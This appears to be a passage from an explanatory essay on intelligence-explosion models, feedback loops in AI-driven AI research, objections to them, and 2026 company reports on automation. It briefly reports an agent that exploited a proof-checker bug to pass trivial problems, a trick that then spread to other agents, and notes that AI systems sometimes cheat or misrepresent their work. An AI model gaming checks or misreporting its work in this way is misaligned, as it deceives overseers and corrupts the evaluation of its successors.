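| 10-fold | the whole process of making a model | 2.1 |

The lowest value implies that progress would gradually slow down after full automation, and the highest implies a dramatic acceleration.

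The model doesn't assume a humanlike mind, but the estimates used in it partly do, because the data come mostly from human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that all kinds of research effort affect progress in the same way, which lets them use the human record to predict what AI researchers would do. A million copies of one AI system might not fit that record. They could duplicate one another's ideas far more than a million people would, which would lower $\lambda$, or they could share results so efficiently that they hardly duplicated anything.

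A shortage of computing power could also hold back progress, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments sometimes predict results at a larger scale, but some ideas that work in small models may fail in large ones.

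### How strong is the feedback now?

The simple model assumes that twice as much software efficiency gives twice as much research effort. Today people still do much of the research, so better software has a smaller effect. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities:

- the return to research effort, which is $r$;
- how much research effort increases when AI systems become more capable;
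- how much more capable AI systems become when software becomes more efficient.

If the product is greater than 1, progress can keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They tentatively estimate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been around 9%. At that rate, a model ten points better makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while self-sustaining acceleration would require about four times.

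The 9% figure comes from a rough calculation based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, so it could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9%, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If that stayed constant, a 1% improvement from outside the loop, such as from hiring more people, would lead to a further 0.6% from AI's own contribution, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If the loop had 90% of the required strength, the total would be 10%. A takeoff could therefore become quite fast before the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself.

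Money creates another loop, because more capable AI brings in more income, which companies can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Building a data centre takes much longer than installing a better algorithm.

### The effect of uneven abilities

The formula for Yudkowsky's sped-up researchers also applies to AI that is superb at most research tasks but not all of them. If AI does a share $f$ of the work 50 times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the total speed-up is

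$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + \frac{f}{50}}$$

If AI works 50 times as fast as human researchers, research speeds up by a factor of about 4.6 when AI does 80% of the work, 14.5 when it does 95%, and 50 when it does everything. Automating the last 5% of the work therefore adds more speed than automating the 15% before it. Research could speed up suddenly when AI overcomes its last weakness, even if that weakness looks minor and AI's other abilities have hardly changed.

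The formula assumes that every task still has to be done, but researchers may be able to reorganise their work to avoid the tasks that AI does badly. For example, suppose a researcher spends 20 hours deciding which of several ideas is most promising and 80 hours testing it. AI can test an idea in 1.6 hours but can't judge which to pick. If she still chooses the idea and AI tests it, the project takes 21.6 hours. If AI tests all the ideas instead, three ideas take 4.8 hours and ten take 16. Testing them all is faster than having her choose as long as there are no more than 13 ideas.

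Rearranging the work like this requires tests that take few resources and a reliable way to recognise a good result. It works well for making a program run faster, because anyone can time the program, but badly when each test requires a three-month training run or when a new theory's value will be obvious only years later. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI to help more with improvements that take few resources to check.

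They also describe how uneven abilities could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 50 times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed from 100 units to 51. Further improvements to it then achieve almost nothing until someone improves the other process. A process may also be close to its limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

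A system that meets a performance-based definition of superintelligence also needs abilities that AI research may not require. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the software loop to accelerate. AI might keep getting better at optimising AI while barely improving at tasks such as running a hospital, because good data about hospitals are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues admit that the two categories aren't fully separate, and that progress in narrow tasks could eventually spread. Until it did, an intelligence explosion in the economists' sense could be under way without producing a system that outperforms people in nearly every domain.

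### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that stories about an intelligence explosion assume an implausible rate of growth for an implausibly long time. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that the philosophical arguments for it don't provide any.

The mathematics partly supports him. In the example with $\lambda = 1.2$, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into less than eight years. That can't happen, so the model must fail at some point. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption. They note that growth in natural systems usually slows long before such a point, which produces an S-shaped curve. But for a fast takeoff, growth only has to last long enough to get from roughly human-level AI to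 superintelligence, and nobody knows how many doublings that would take.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining the historical rate of chip improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that a company could start 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips. This addresses the supply of researchers well, but ideas could still get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows. The models already include this possibility, which $\beta$ measures.

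He also objects that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, engineers might have to keep doubling a system's computing power just to add the same number of points to its score each time. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, this wouldn't necessarily prevent an explosion. If each point makes research 9% more productive, a steady gain in points produces exponential growth in research productivity.

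Thorstad's strongest arguments are about bottlenecks and physical limits, because faster thinking doesn't directly remove them. For example, training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as repeatedly improving a model that has already been trained, but they have no direct evidence of how much these methods can achieve.

### Routes without a single mind

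In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether a superintelligence has to be a single agent. He proposed that advanced AI could be a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, which he called "Comprehensive AI Services". One system might design chips, another translate documents and another find errors in programs. Developing new AI would itself be a set of such jobs, so the whole collection could improve faster and faster even if no individual system rewrote itself or had a goal beyond its current task.

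This resembles the company with a separate program for every field, except that the programs help build their own replacements. It shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't logically require a mind that wants to become more intelligent. It is less certain that developers would keep the services separate. Genewein and colleagues point out that human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to let AI systems work with fewer interruptions. A company coordinating thousands of services might prefer a single agent that could manage the whole project.

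Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data. They could discover a fundamentally different kind of AI, although nobody can predict when. Many AGI systems could form a collective that achieves more than any of its members. Or AI systems could improve AI, as in the economists' models.

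The first and third routes could produce a superintelligence in which no individual system is a genius. If progress stopped at human level but computers kept getting cheaper, developers could run millions of AGI systems and organise them like a company. Its chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so it wouldn't need many layers of management. But human organisations also benefit from employing specialists. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from doing many things at once, and that it is unclear how much similar systems can gain from specialisation.

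The fourth route can involve better algorithms, but AI systems can also produce proofs, programs and other data that later systems learn from, much as people learn from textbooks. Or they can divide up their work more efficiently and use the freed resources to expand. Genewein and colleagues compare these three kinds of improvement to genetic evolution, cultural evolution and cooperation. Human genes change slowly, so people have recently improved mainly through culture and cooperation. The balance among the three could be very different for AI systems, because their code can change in an afternoon.

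They also list seven frictions that might slow or stop progress, along with something that might relieve each of them:

| Friction | What might relieve it |
|---|---|
| Too little new high-quality data | data from simulations and from AI systems themselves |
| Not enough money, chips or energy | income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Current kinds of neural network can't reach AGI | new methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
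| Research gets harder | better and cheaper AI researchers |
| AI systems can't form new concepts | large collectives, or learning by interacting with the world |
| Nobody can test superhuman systems fast enough | AI that helps to write tests and check answers |
| Deliberate slowdown after accidents or public opposition | competition between companies and countries |

The friction about concepts depends most directly on how AI differs from people. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, argues that systems trained on human writing inherit our concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. He and his colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, and think it very unlikely that it could work out general relativity. They are probably right, but no person could have done so from the same books either, because it took centuries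 of new mathematics and experiments. A better test would let the model do experiments as well. If AI does need experiments to form new concepts, the speed of those experiments could limit its progress in some fields.

AI systems are already hard to test. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, although several other agents objected and organised a boycott. If AI systems used such a flawed test to improve their successors, the scores would keep rising while the systems learned nothing useful. Sharing discoveries instantly would make this worse, because it would spread bad tricks as quickly as good ideas.

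### AI research by AI in 2026

AI systems already do a large share of the work at the companies that build them, although most of the figures come from those companies. Chan and colleagues, who include Eth, Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, summarise several of the companies' reports. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate this work, and no outside group has published a check of the ratings.

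OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still choose the priorities. This claim, too, is based on the company's own measurement.

Even these figures are compatible with a modest acceleration. If the 26% of work that AI led at Anthropic had previously taken 26% of the time, doing it 50 times faster would make the whole process only about 1.34 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because AI also helps people with the other 74% and does some work that nobody would otherwise have had time to do. It could be lower if AI gets mostly the easy or unimportant tasks. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily produce better models.

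Other evidence suggests that AI systems are still uneven at research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed, and that an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work.

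Chan and colleagues conclude that AI hasn't yet increased productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper for this, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. Chan and colleagues also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, do research projects that take people months. Those forecasts assume that the recent trend continues, and a single persistent weakness could make them wrong.

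### Would anyone see it coming?

Schneider warned that people who wait for AI to resemble an ordinary person could miss the approach of superintelligence. The economic models strengthen her warning because the software loop depends only on research output.

A superintelligence might be hard to recognise. Genewein and colleagues remark that nobody would notice one that received only mundane tasks. Their definition compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which would be impractical to test. Researchers can check whether a system plays superhuman chess, but they have no established way to measure superhuman ability in general.

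The companies will also use their best research systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before outsiders learn of it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that do research. They ask companies to publish this, along with how fast their software is becoming more efficient and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory. Outsiders could use these figures to detect an acceleration whether or not the AI systems causing it resembled human scientists.
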